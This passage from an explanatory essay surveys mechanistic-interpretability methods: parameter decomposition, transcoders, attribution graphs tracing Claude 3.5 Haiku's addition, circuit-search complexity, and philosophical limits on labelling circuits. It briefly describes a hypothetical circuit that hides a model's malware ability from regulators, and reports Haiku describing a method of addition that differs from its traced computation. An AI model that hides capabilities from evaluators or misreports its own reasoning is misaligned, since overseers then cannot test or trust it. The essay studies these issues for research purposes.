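To meet the second and third requirements, the method must identify which parts are necessary for each input. A separate network uses the model's activations to assign each part an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. If a part has importance 0, removing it shouldn't affect the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues explain why it is not enough to test a split by removing all the unimportant parts at once and checking whether the output changes. For every text in the training data, an algorithm could make up a part that gives the right output for that text alone, then mark it as the only important part for that text. These parts would pass the test, but they would form a lookup table unrelated to how the network works.

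They therefore multiply each part by a number $m_c$ and require the output to stay almost the same for every choice of these numbers between $g_c$ and 1:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^\top, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

Important parts have to stay, but unimportant ones can be kept, shrunk or removed. The lookup table fails this test because leaving in the parts made for other texts ruins the output. The test also detects parts that cancel each other out. Suppose one part raises the score for "Paris" by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both has no effect, but removing only one does, so the method has to count both as important.

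If a network is split into 10,000 parts, of which 200 are important, there are more than $10^{2900}$ ways to remove some of the other 9,800. The 2025 version tried random combinations, which can easily miss the few that do serious damage. The adversarial version also searches for the most harmful combination and trains the parts to withstand it.

One of their examples shows how much the choice of test matters. The model had to predict the closing bracket after the text `< u , v`. Fourteen parts were enough when all the others were absent, but they failed completely when the search algorithm could bring others back. For a similar prediction earlier in the same text, Bushnaq and colleagues had used the harder test to select an account with 162 parts.

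### A language model in 10,000 parts

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model they had trained, which has 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices, which contain about 28 million of the parameters, but not its table of tokens. The method could use up to 38,912 parts but used only about 10,000. On average, 205 of these were important at each position in a text.

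| What remained of the model | Loss | Share of the original training that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| The original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| The important parts, with random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the important parts | 2.94 | 12% |

The small gap between the losses represents a lot of training, because language models improve quickly at first and slowly afterwards. With only its important parts, the model does about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. That is similar to the 10% for GPT-4, where the autoencoder replaced only one layer. The comparison is rough because the two models are very different, but both figures show that a lot is still missing.

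Many of the parts have roles that are easy to describe. One in the second layer is active on conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and another on the word "it". In that layer, every part that helps compute queries or keys is spread over several attention heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed one query part, attention to recent tokens fell in several heads. A researcher studying one head at a time would have seen pieces of this procedure in different heads. Transcoders can't find procedures like this, because they replace only the MLPs.

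### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the model's MLPs. With the same number of active parts, parameter decomposition increased the loss less than the transcoders did. But the comparison wasn't quite fair, because parameter decomposition learns to preserve the model's final output, while transcoders normally learn to reproduce activations layer by layer. When the researchers trained the transcoders on the final output too, the advantage disappeared. The best transcoders increased the loss by 0.23 with 16 active features per layer, compared with 0.42 for parameter decomposition.

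The transcoders did this well only under the conditions they had trained in. Some had trained only on the original model's activations, and they increased the loss by about 3 when they received activations containing errors from the transcoders in earlier layers. Others had trained with those errors and did badly without them, so they had evidently learned to compensate for them. Parameter decomposition increased the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in all these conditions. This stability matters more than the best score for understanding how the original model works.

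Parameter decomposition also seems to avoid feature splitting. Between 6,500 and 7,000 parts were in use whether the researchers provided half as many as in the main experiment or four times as many. With transcoders, a longer list simply meant more features in use. (The figure of 10,000 parts comes from a different definition of "in use", so even here the count depends partly on the researcher.)

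The number of parts is stable between runs, but the parts themselves differ. With different random seeds, the directions that parts write to had an average best match of 0.48, compared with 0.81 for ordinary transcoders. For whole parts, which have to match in both what they read and what they write, the average was 0.28. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters. A network might have many equally faithful decompositions, and they consider faithfulness more important than agreement between runs. Even so, two researchers who used the method on the same model could get substantially different lists of parts, and neither could claim that theirs was the only correct one.

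### Editing one part by hand

A good way to test an understanding of a part is to predict what changing it will do. Bushnaq and colleagues found a part in the third layer that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)", but hardly at all on colons elsewhere. They left the direction it reads unchanged and replaced the direction it writes with one that raises the score of the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

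Bushnaq and colleagues compared this hand edit with LoRA, a standard technique that trains a small adjustment to a model's weights from examples. With only 10 examples, LoRA changed the text around emoticons less than the hand edit did, but had larger side effects on other text. With 947 examples, LoRA did better than the hand edit on both measures. They say they picked this task because the model had a few parts that dealt only with emoticons. The edit confirms what this part does, but it is useful for changing a model mainly when there are few training examples.

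### The gap to current models

Even Qwen3-32B has almost 500 times as many parameters as this model. Nobody knows how the number of parts grows with model size. If it grew in proportion to the number of parameters, Qwen3-32B would have about 11 million parts and would need more than 200,000 of them for each token.

The computing required would also be a problem. The network that identifies the important parts has about 540 million parameters, going by its published dimensions, eight times as many as the language model it helps to explain. It trained on about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the language model, so training this network alone took roughly twice as much computing as training the model. Its size also matters for interpretation, because *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which develops the method further, defines a part by what it reads, what it writes and when it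 is used. At present, a large network that nobody has interpreted determines when each part is used.

The decomposition is also less robust than Bushnaq and colleagues would like. They measured how far the predictions moved from the original model's when the search algorithm removed supposedly unimportant parts, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The difference was 0.8 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320, so some combinations of these parts still matter a lot. But demanding complete robustness could rule out good decompositions, because a thorough search can add up many tiny effects that never matter in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues don't yet know how much robustness to require.

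The method relies on different inputs needing different parts. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post about this work, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, says the method would probably struggle to separate many circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token. Bushnaq and colleagues also say they have no general measure of how simple a part is, and their penalties are only substitutes for one.

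The parts also cover only the linear steps of the computation. Each neuron in an MLP applies a nonlinear function, between the two weight matrices, to the combined output of all the parts that feed into it. One part's effect can therefore depend on which others are active. Even a complete list of correctly described parts would not explain how the model gets from a prompt to its answer.

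## How the parts combine to produce an output

The same features can push a model towards two different answers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The model has features that are active on the sum "4 + 5", and by default they raise the score of "9". But when the model completes a line of code containing "(4 + 5) * 3", the same features also help it produce 27. The label "active on 4 + 5" is accurate in both cases, but a reader can't tell from it which effect will be stronger.

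Someone who wanted to find every effect like this might check the parts in pairs and triples. For a million parts, the numbers are

$$\binom{1{,}000{,}000}{2} \approx 5 \times 10^{11}, \qquad \binom{1{,}000{,}000}{3} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{17}$$

At one second each, the pairs would take about 16,000 years and the triples over 5 billion.

Most of these combinations never matter, because a part can affect only later parts of the computation and only a few parts are active at once. In the largest list of features Anthropic made for Haiku in this work, about 235 of 30 million were active on each token, which makes about 27,000 pairs. Attention also connects features at different tokens, so a ten-token prompt, with about 2,350 active features, has up to 2.8 million pairs. A different prompt activates different features.

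### Tracing one answer

An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced which others, and which influenced the output, on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to make one.

The first step is to build a replacement model, in which more readable parts take the place of the MLPs. These parts are the features of a cross-layer transcoder. Like the transcoders in the previous section, it learns to predict the MLPs' outputs, but each feature can contribute to its own layer and to every later one:

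$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{k \to \ell}\, a_k$$

Here $a_k$ holds the activations of the features in layer $k$, $W_{k \to \ell}$ holds the directions those features write in layer $\ell$, and $\hat{y}_\ell$ approximates that layer's MLP output. If a network strengthens the same signal over several layers, ordinary transcoders need a feature for it in each layer, while a cross-layer transcoder can use one. In one comparison, using a cross-layer transcoder shortened the average path from prompt to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

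The replacement model is a rough copy of the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested one built for an 18-layer research model, using only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement's top prediction matched the original's about half the time.

The second step corrects the copy for one prompt. The researchers run the original model, measure the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's version, and add that difference to the copy as an error term. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each head takes from each position, and hold them fixed. These corrections guarantee that the copy produces exactly the same output as the original, so the match isn't evidence that the two work in the same way. The error terms appear in the graph with no explanation of where they came from.

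The third step, attribution, measures the influence of each feature on each later one. With attention fixed and the MLPs replaced, this is a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The activation of the earlier feature $s$ is $a_s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the later feature $t$. The influences on $t$ add up to its total input, and $t$ becomes active if the total passes a threshold. If the threshold is 1 and two features contribute 0.7 and 0.6, $t$ is active only when both are present.

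The full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so the fourth step is pruning. The researchers ignore the signs of the influences and rescale them so that those on each feature add up to 1. If $M$ is the table of these direct influences, $M^2$ gives the influences through two steps, $M^3$ through three, and so on. The total influence is

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

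They then keep the items with the most influence on the output. The table shows the results for one prompt that ends in an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important items comes from items still in the graph other than error terms.

| Items kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of items and tens of thousands of connections, so researchers manually group features that have similar roles. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this, but none of their methods produced all the groupings they needed.

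Finally, the researchers check the result by intervening on the original model. They reverse the sign of a group of features and see whether the other groups and the output change as the graph predicts.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced how it produced 95. The graph has several paths that run in parallel. These are the two that differ most:

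| Path | Features for the two numbers | Features that combine them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit | "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" | "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" | "the sum ends in 5" |
| Rough size | "near 30" and "near 59" | "near 36 plus near 60" | "the sum is near 92" |

A third path works at medium precision. No path gives the answer alone, but 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. Features near the end of the model receive input from these paths and raise the score of "95". The network that added modulo 113 also combined several partial answers, but they all came from the same procedure.

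The features in the third column are necessary because no feature can detect a sum directly from the two numbers. Before the threshold, a feature's input is one contribution from the first number plus another from the second, which we can write as $f(a,b) = g(a) + h(b)$. It follows that

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to pass its threshold for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But then it would also pass for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, where it should be inactive. The model first needs features for particular combinations, like the entries in an addition table.

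The interventions mostly confirmed the paths. When the researchers suppressed "ends in 6", the last-digit path weakened, the rough-size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Suppressing the rough-size features did not affect the last-digit path. When the researchers suppressed "ends in 9", the model answered 91. This counts against explaining the 8 in 98 as 9 plus 9, since 6 plus 6 would then have given 92. The researchers could predict from the graph which path would fail, but not what the model would then answer.

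The researchers could also check their labels unusually strictly for addition, because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found many mistakes in labels they had based on ordinary text. For example, they had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5", but it was active only for numbers ending in 6 and 9. Researchers can't check labels for refusal features this way, because they have no complete list of cases.

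A model's explanation of how it reached an answer may not match the computation that produced it, so asking the model can't replace tracing it. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same parallel paths as before. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, separately from learning to add.

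### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced free software for drawing these graphs on open models, also describes the graphs as partially revealing a model's steps.

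One measure of the gap is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt. In a representative graph from Ameisen and colleagues, that share was 61% before pruning, and the other 39% came from error terms. Pruning and grouping then remove more detail, and the diagrams in the papers often leave out necessary but dull features, such as one for "this is a maths problem".

The errors are largest on unusual text. In one test, a user asked for malware in scrambled capital letters and the model refused. Almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace what led to the refusal. Prompts like this matter a lot for safety, and the transcoder copies the model badly on them because they differ so much from its training text.

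Fixing the attention patterns causes a different problem, because the graph then can't explain them. In the Okafor example, the graph would show that the earlier "Okafor" raised the score of "Okafor", but not why the model attended to the earlier name, which is the most important part of the circuit. Ameisen and colleagues found the same gap when Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that features marking B as correct led the model to answer "B", but not how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. Explaining attention would mean considering pairs of features, one from each of the two positions, so the number of possible causes would grow with the square of the number of features.

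The graphs also show only active features, although a feature's inactivity can be the reason for an answer. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. The researchers found these suppressed features by comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about an invented person, Michael Batkin. A graph of the Jordan question alone would not have included them.

Even the connections that appear in a graph may differ from those in the original model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening one another over several layers. A graph from cross-layer transcoders replaced the repeated Copenhagen features with features in the first layer. The second graph is easier to read, but it is less accurate if the model actually strengthens the signal gradually.

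Ameisen and colleagues tested this more generally by switching features off in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated with the measured effect at 0.72, so the graphs are a useful guide. When they made the same changes in the original and the corrected copy, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew over the following layers.

### One prompt and the whole network

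An attribution graph is like a record of one run of a program. If a library book comes back two days early, a record of the late-fee function shows that it compared −2 with zero and returned zero, but not the daily rate or the maximum fee. Reading the function's code shows what it does in every case. Learning the same about a network would require an account that isn't tied to one prompt.

Some pieces of a graph apply to other prompts. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also active in tables, astronomical measurements and citations. In one citation, the model had to give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960. The answer, 1995, is 1959 + 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. They don't yet know what triggers addition in all these different settings.

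Other pieces are harder to carry over from one prompt to another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them. If each prompt uses a different selection of "during" features, a researcher can't combine the graphs simply by overlaying them.

Researchers can instead study the fixed connections between features, which are the same for every prompt. The direct connection from feature $i$ to feature $j$, $V_{ij}$, is the dot product of what $i$ writes with what $j$ reads. But millions of features share the residual stream, so two features can have a strong connection by accident even if they are never active together. For this reason, many of the strongest connections of a feature for naming games made no sense.

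Ameisen and colleagues reduced this interference by taking into account how often two features are active together:

$$V_{ij}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many texts. Many more of the connections then made sense. But if one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, and the formula gives zero for what may be an important connection. It also leaves out everything that travels through attention. The researchers had more success when they restricted themselves to features active on addition problems, where most of the connections were readable. For the network as a whole, they found the connections rather difficult to understand.

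Behaviour that spans many tokens is even harder to interpret, because each graph explains only one token. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The researchers could change the last word by changing these features at the line break, but not at any other token.

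The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the transcoder sometimes lacks a feature for the word. Explaining a 500-token answer would take 500 graphs, one per token, and the step that determines the outcome could be hundreds of tokens before the end, at a token nobody had graphed.

### How hard the search for a circuit can be

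If a computer could find circuits automatically, researchers could avoid much of this labour. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied how long such a search must take in networks of ReLU neurons without attention. They defined a circuit as any selection of neurons with the connections between them. Two of their questions were whether some circuit of at most a given size produces the same output as the whole network on one particular input, and whether a single circuit within that size limit does so on every possible input.

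A computer could in principle answer the first question by trying every selection of neurons, but the modular-addition network's 512 neurons allow $2^{512}$ selections, or about $10^{154}$, which is far too many to try. Adolfi and colleagues proved that both questions are NP-hard, so if P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no method can always answer them in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size.

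Their proof uses a problem that computer scientists already knew to be NP-hard, which is to decide whether a group of people contains $k$ who all know one another. They showed how to turn any such problem into a network with one neuron for each person, one for each acquaintance, and two more. The network has a sufficient circuit of size

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2} + k + 2$$

exactly when the $k$ people exist. For three people, the circuit needs three neurons for the people, three for their acquaintances and the two extra ones, making eight. A fast method for finding the smallest circuit would therefore also find the group of acquaintances.

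Looking only for small circuits doesn't avoid the problem, and neither do several kinds of approximation. No fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, whether that number is 10 or 10,000. Fast methods also can't guarantee a circuit within an arbitrarily small percentage of the smallest size. These proofs don't rule out a looser guarantee, such as a circuit no more than twice the smallest size.

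All these guarantees concern the worst case, so a method has to work on every network, including those built to encode puzzles about acquaintances. Adolfi and colleagues also argue that every fast method must fail on more than a small number of cases. But this result covers all possible networks, and the ones that training produces may be much easier. Finding the shortest route through many stops is also NP-hard, yet delivery companies find good routes every day.

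Researchers also rarely need the smallest circuit. Nanda and colleagues explained the modular-addition network without searching through selections of neurons, because they could use the waves in its parameters to decide where to look. Adolfi and colleagues recommend methods like this, which exploit knowledge of the problem or restrictions on the network. They warn that people don't understand current shortcuts well and that errors from these shortcuts can accumulate. A shortcut may also fail without any visible sign.

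### A faster shortcut

Many automatic methods estimate what would happen to the output if someone changed each part or connection. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, propose a cheaper method called CircuitLasso. It records the activations of all the parts on many inputs, then tries to predict each part from a few earlier ones:

$$\min_A \; \|X - A^\top X\|^2 + \lambda \|A\|_1$$

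$X$ holds the recorded activations, and $A$ holds the strengths of the connections, which can only run from earlier parts to later ones. The second term, like the penalty in a sparse autoencoder, removes weak connections.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on 17 transformers whose circuits were already known.

| Method | Average number of wrong connections | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
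| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 seconds |
| EAP-ig, the most accurate existing method tested | 2.98 | 49.1 seconds |
| EAP, a simpler version | 3.61 | 33.7 seconds |

CircuitLasso is about three times as fast as EAP-ig and almost as accurate. It can also produce one circuit for a whole task, rather than just for one prompt.

However, CircuitLasso observes the model without changing it, so it can link features that tend to be active together but don't affect each other. In GPT-2 small, it linked a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words like "himself", probably because the two often occur in the same sentence. Yin and colleagues describe the method as a simplified stand-in for the model's computation and warn against reading its connections as exact causes. They have traced feature circuits through the layers only in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019.

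A threefold speed-up also doesn't change how the problem grows. With 32,000 features in each layer, there are about a billion possible connections between two neighbouring layers. On a separate task with a 9-billion-parameter model, CircuitLasso selected 59 features in 107 seconds, while an older method took 908 seconds. Neither time includes how long people spent working out what the features meant.

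### Whether larger models have more scattered circuits

Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow. The evidence from transcoders is mixed. The largest transcoder for Haiku had three times as many features as the largest one for the 18-layer model, yet its reconstruction error was higher (21.7% compared with 11.5%). But Ameisen and colleagues used Haiku for the addition example because its patterns were clearer than the smaller model's.

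Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that the design of a model's attention matters more than its size. He compared three Pythia models, in which every attention head has its own keys and values, with three Qwen2.5 models, in which groups of heads share them. He counted how many heads he had to switch off, one after another, to cause 80% of the possible damage on three tasks. In the first task, the model has to work out that the person John gave something to was Mary. In the second, it has to continue a repeated sequence, as in the Okafor example, and in the third, it has to recall a fact.

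| Task | Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | Pythia, 6.9 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the recipient | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Continue a repeated sequence | 22 | 28 | 6 | 6 |
| Recall a fact | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 |

The differences between the two families are much larger than those between sizes. Size doesn't have a consistent effect within Pythia. The figures for facts come from questions that all the Pythia models could answer. When Venkatesh instead tested each model on every question it could answer, the number of heads fell from 36 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model to 4 in the 6.9-billion-parameter one.

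These results are good evidence against the idea that circuits always become more scattered as models grow, at least up to 7 billion parameters. They are weaker evidence that shared keys and values explain the difference. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in their training data, tokens and training methods, and that only a comparison of otherwise identical models could settle the question. The counts also aren't fully comparable, because four sets of keys and values serve 28 heads in the larger Qwen2.5 model. Removing one set there affects seven heads, while in Pythia it affects only one.

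The single critical head may also be less informative than it sounds. In both Qwen2.5 models in the table, this head is in the first layer for both naming the recipient and recalling facts. This could mean that the first layer does general processing that many tasks need. If so, removing the head would ruin the answer without revealing where the model stores the fact. Even if the head is specific to the circuit, a researcher would still have to work out what it computes and how later layers use the result.

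## What makes one interpretation the right one

The programmer who wrote the function "late_fee" decided what it was for, so a reader who thinks it computes something else is wrong. Nobody decided what a neuron or a circuit in a trained network was for, so if a label for one can be right or wrong, some other fact has to make it so. The main candidates are what activates the part, what the part causes, and what role it plays in the whole system.

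### Three labels for one transistor

These candidates can disagree even in a machine that people understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017), two neuroscientists studied a simulation of the processor from an early Atari games console. The processor's designers knew the purpose of every part. The neuroscientists recorded all 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) while the simulated processor started up three games, then analysed the recordings with standard methods from brain research.

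A few transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. Jonas and Kording also removed the transistors one at a time. In 1,560 cases no game would start, in 1,565 every game still started, and in the remaining 385 only some did. The transistors do simple jobs that aren't specific to any game, such as helping to add two binary digits, but someone who didn't know the chip might conclude from these results that it had a transistor for Donkey Kong.

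If a transistor in one of these adding circuits showed both patterns, it would get three different labels. Jonas and Kording don't report whether any transistor showed both.

| What fixes the meaning | How to find out | Label |
|---|---|---|
| What activates it | Record when it switches on | Brightness detector |
| What it causes | Remove it and see what stops working | Donkey Kong transistor |
| Its role in the whole | Trace how it works with its neighbours | Part of an adder |

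All three labels rest on real observations, but only "part of an adder" is likely to help much in predicting what the transistor does in a fourth game. The link with brightness probably reflects differences between stages of a game. The effects of removing transistors are hard to interpret because starting a game uses many of the chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation.

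Engineers can easily recognise the role here because they already know what an adder is, just as the reader of the debugger already knew what a breakpoint was.

### What activates a part

Philosophers have asked for decades what makes a state of the brain represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends borrowing their distinction between a vehicle (the internal part that represents something) and its content (what it represents). Interpretability researchers use "feature" for both. A researcher can locate a vehicle down to the direction in the residual stream and still be wrong about its content.

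According to one family of theories, based on information, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says this works well for perception, as with the brain's edge-detecting neurons, but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Researchers rely on such correlations when they label a neuron by reading the texts that activate it.

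This approach has trouble explaining mistakes. If a neuron represents whatever activates it, and it responds to cats and sometimes to fur hats, then it represents "cats or fur hats" and none of its responses can be errors. Some philosophers avoid this by counting only the correlations that held while the system was evolving or learning. If there were no fur hats in the training photographs, the response to a hat is an error. But if every cat in training was also cat-shaped, the training history doesn't determine whether the neuron represents cats or cat-shaped things.

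There is also a practical problem, because the texts a researcher happens to use can suggest the wrong label. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied a language model that Google released in 2018. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through the model and looked at the ten that activated each chosen neuron most strongly. These are the results for neuron 221 in the last layer:

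| Collection | Sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | Questions about the meaning of songs |
| Wikipedia passages for answering questions | Events with dates, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940 |
| Novels | Characters taking things out of pockets and cases |

The neurons that Bolukbasi and colleagues examined had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. A researcher who had used only one collection would have found a clear pattern and probably given the neuron a misleading label.

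Two people judged whether each group of ten sentences had something in common, without knowing whether the sentences came from a neuron or a random selection. Both found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, compared with 14% of the random selections. They also found one for 82% of random directions, which combine all the neurons in arbitrary proportions. So a clear pattern in the top sentences is poor evidence that a neuron has a special meaning.

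Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the ones furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so a different group lies furthest along the same direction. They recommend testing every label on several collections. The "neurons" in this study are entries in a layer's output, which is more like Qwen3-32B's residual stream than its MLP neurons. The result therefore doesn't settle the dispute over whether MLP neurons have one meaning.

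### What a part causes, and its role

Other theories say that a state's content depends on its use, meaning what the state causes. Researchers rely on use when they change an activation and watch the output. Chalmers discusses an experiment in which Meng and others edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, which suggests that the edit had changed a fact rather than a phrase. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The model's behaviour therefore doesn't perfectly fit either "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" or "say Rome after Eiffel Tower". Chalmers says that use often leaves content undetermined in this way, and that philosophers increasingly combine use with information.

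He gives an example in which the two agree. Kenneth Li and others trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained a simple classifier to detect from its activations whether a given square held a black piece. When they changed the activations to the pattern for a white piece, the network made moves that fit a board with a white piece on that square. The two results together are better evidence than either alone, because a classifier can pick up information that the network never uses.

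A part's role includes how it interacts with the other parts, which Chalmers counts as a kind of use. He points out that a model with active features for "kill" and "humans" could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", depending on how the features combine. Similarly, a system that represents a war might expect one or be trying to start one.

Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that can each be accurately described as "withholding information." The first hides a model's ability to write malware when regulators are testing it, the second withholds public figures' home addresses, and the third directs someone with chest pain to emergency care instead of offering a diagnosis. A safety researcher would want to remove only the first, even though the same description fits all three.

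Labels that describe a part's role are the most informative but the hardest to establish. Each part's role depends on what the other parts do, so a researcher can't confirm the labels one at a time and has to test a whole account of how several parts work together.

### Causal abstraction

The most developed test of this kind uses causal abstraction, which compares a network with a simpler algorithm. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two and then adds the third to the result. The researcher runs it on 1, 2 and 4, then on 5, 3 and 6. The researcher then copies the activations that supposedly hold 5 + 3 = 8 from the second run into the first and changes nothing else. If the researcher is right, the network will now answer 8 + 4 = 12 instead of 7. If those activations actually hold the sum of the last two numbers, which is 9 in the second run, it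 will answer 1 + 9 = 10.

In general, an algorithm $A$ is a causal abstraction of a network $N$ if matching interventions have matching effects:

$$\tau\big(N(x, I)\big) = A\big(x, \omega(I)\big)$$

Here $N(x, I)$ stands for the network's activations on input $x$ after an intervention $I$, such as the swap above. The map $\tau$ translates activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and $\omega(I)$ is the corresponding change to the algorithm. Trying every possible swap is rarely practical, so researchers usually try a sample and report how often the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats this rate as a measure of how closely the network matches the algorithm.

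*Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes this framework as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, partly to guard against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings. An account that fails the test is wrong or incomplete, but passing doesn't make an account the only correct one. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even a match between a network and an algorithm under every intervention doesn't show where in the network each variable is. A stricter definition requires each variable to have its own group of activations, separate from all the others.

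### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues counted how many explanations of a network could pass the field's tests (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025). They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two layers of three neurons and only 18 connections, so a computer could check every possible circuit in it.

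They searched in two ways. First, they found every circuit that computed XOR correctly with the rest of the network removed, then looked for every consistent way to label each circuit's neurons as logical operations. They found 85 such circuits, with an average of 535.8 sets of labels each. Second, they started from an algorithm and looked for places in the network where swaps had exactly the predicted effects. They tried two algorithms for XOR, and both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways. Together, the two searches produced 45,702 explanations.

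Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs. To label it as a logical operation, a researcher has to decide which activations count as 1.

| Inputs | Activation | Counting anything above 0.5 as 1 | Counting anything above 1.5 as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron computes "at least one input is 1" with the lower threshold and "both inputs are 1" with the higher one. Both labels fit all the data, and each choice affects which labels are possible for later neurons, so the number of combinations grows quickly.

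Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. They say that most of the 45,702 explanations are incompatible. When they widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that started from algorithms. These medians exclude networks for which a search found no explanations.

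These counts probably overstate the problem. Two circuits count separately even if they differ only by one unimportant connection. The search also allowed only labels with two values, which rules out "adds the inputs", the best description of the made-up neuron. And a circuit only had to work with everything else removed, the kind of easy test that Bushnaq and colleagues rejected for parameter decomposition. Networks that learned several operations at once had fewer explanations, so networks that perform more tasks may have fewer competing explanations.

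The problem also occurs beyond XOR. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. They also question whether needing one more neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account.

### A map that fits any algorithm

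The three-number example assumed that the researcher knew which activations held the sum. In practice, a variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers train a map to find it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proved that if this map can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any algorithm fits almost any network.

The proof assumes that the network does the task correctly and has enough neurons to match the algorithm's variables. It also assumes that every input produces different activations in each layer, and that each layer has some activations that lead to each possible answer. A complicated enough map can then recover the input from the activations and calculate the value the algorithm's variable should have. When a researcher changes that variable, the map supplies activations that make the network give the expected answer, so every swap succeeds,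 but only because the map itself carries out the algorithm.

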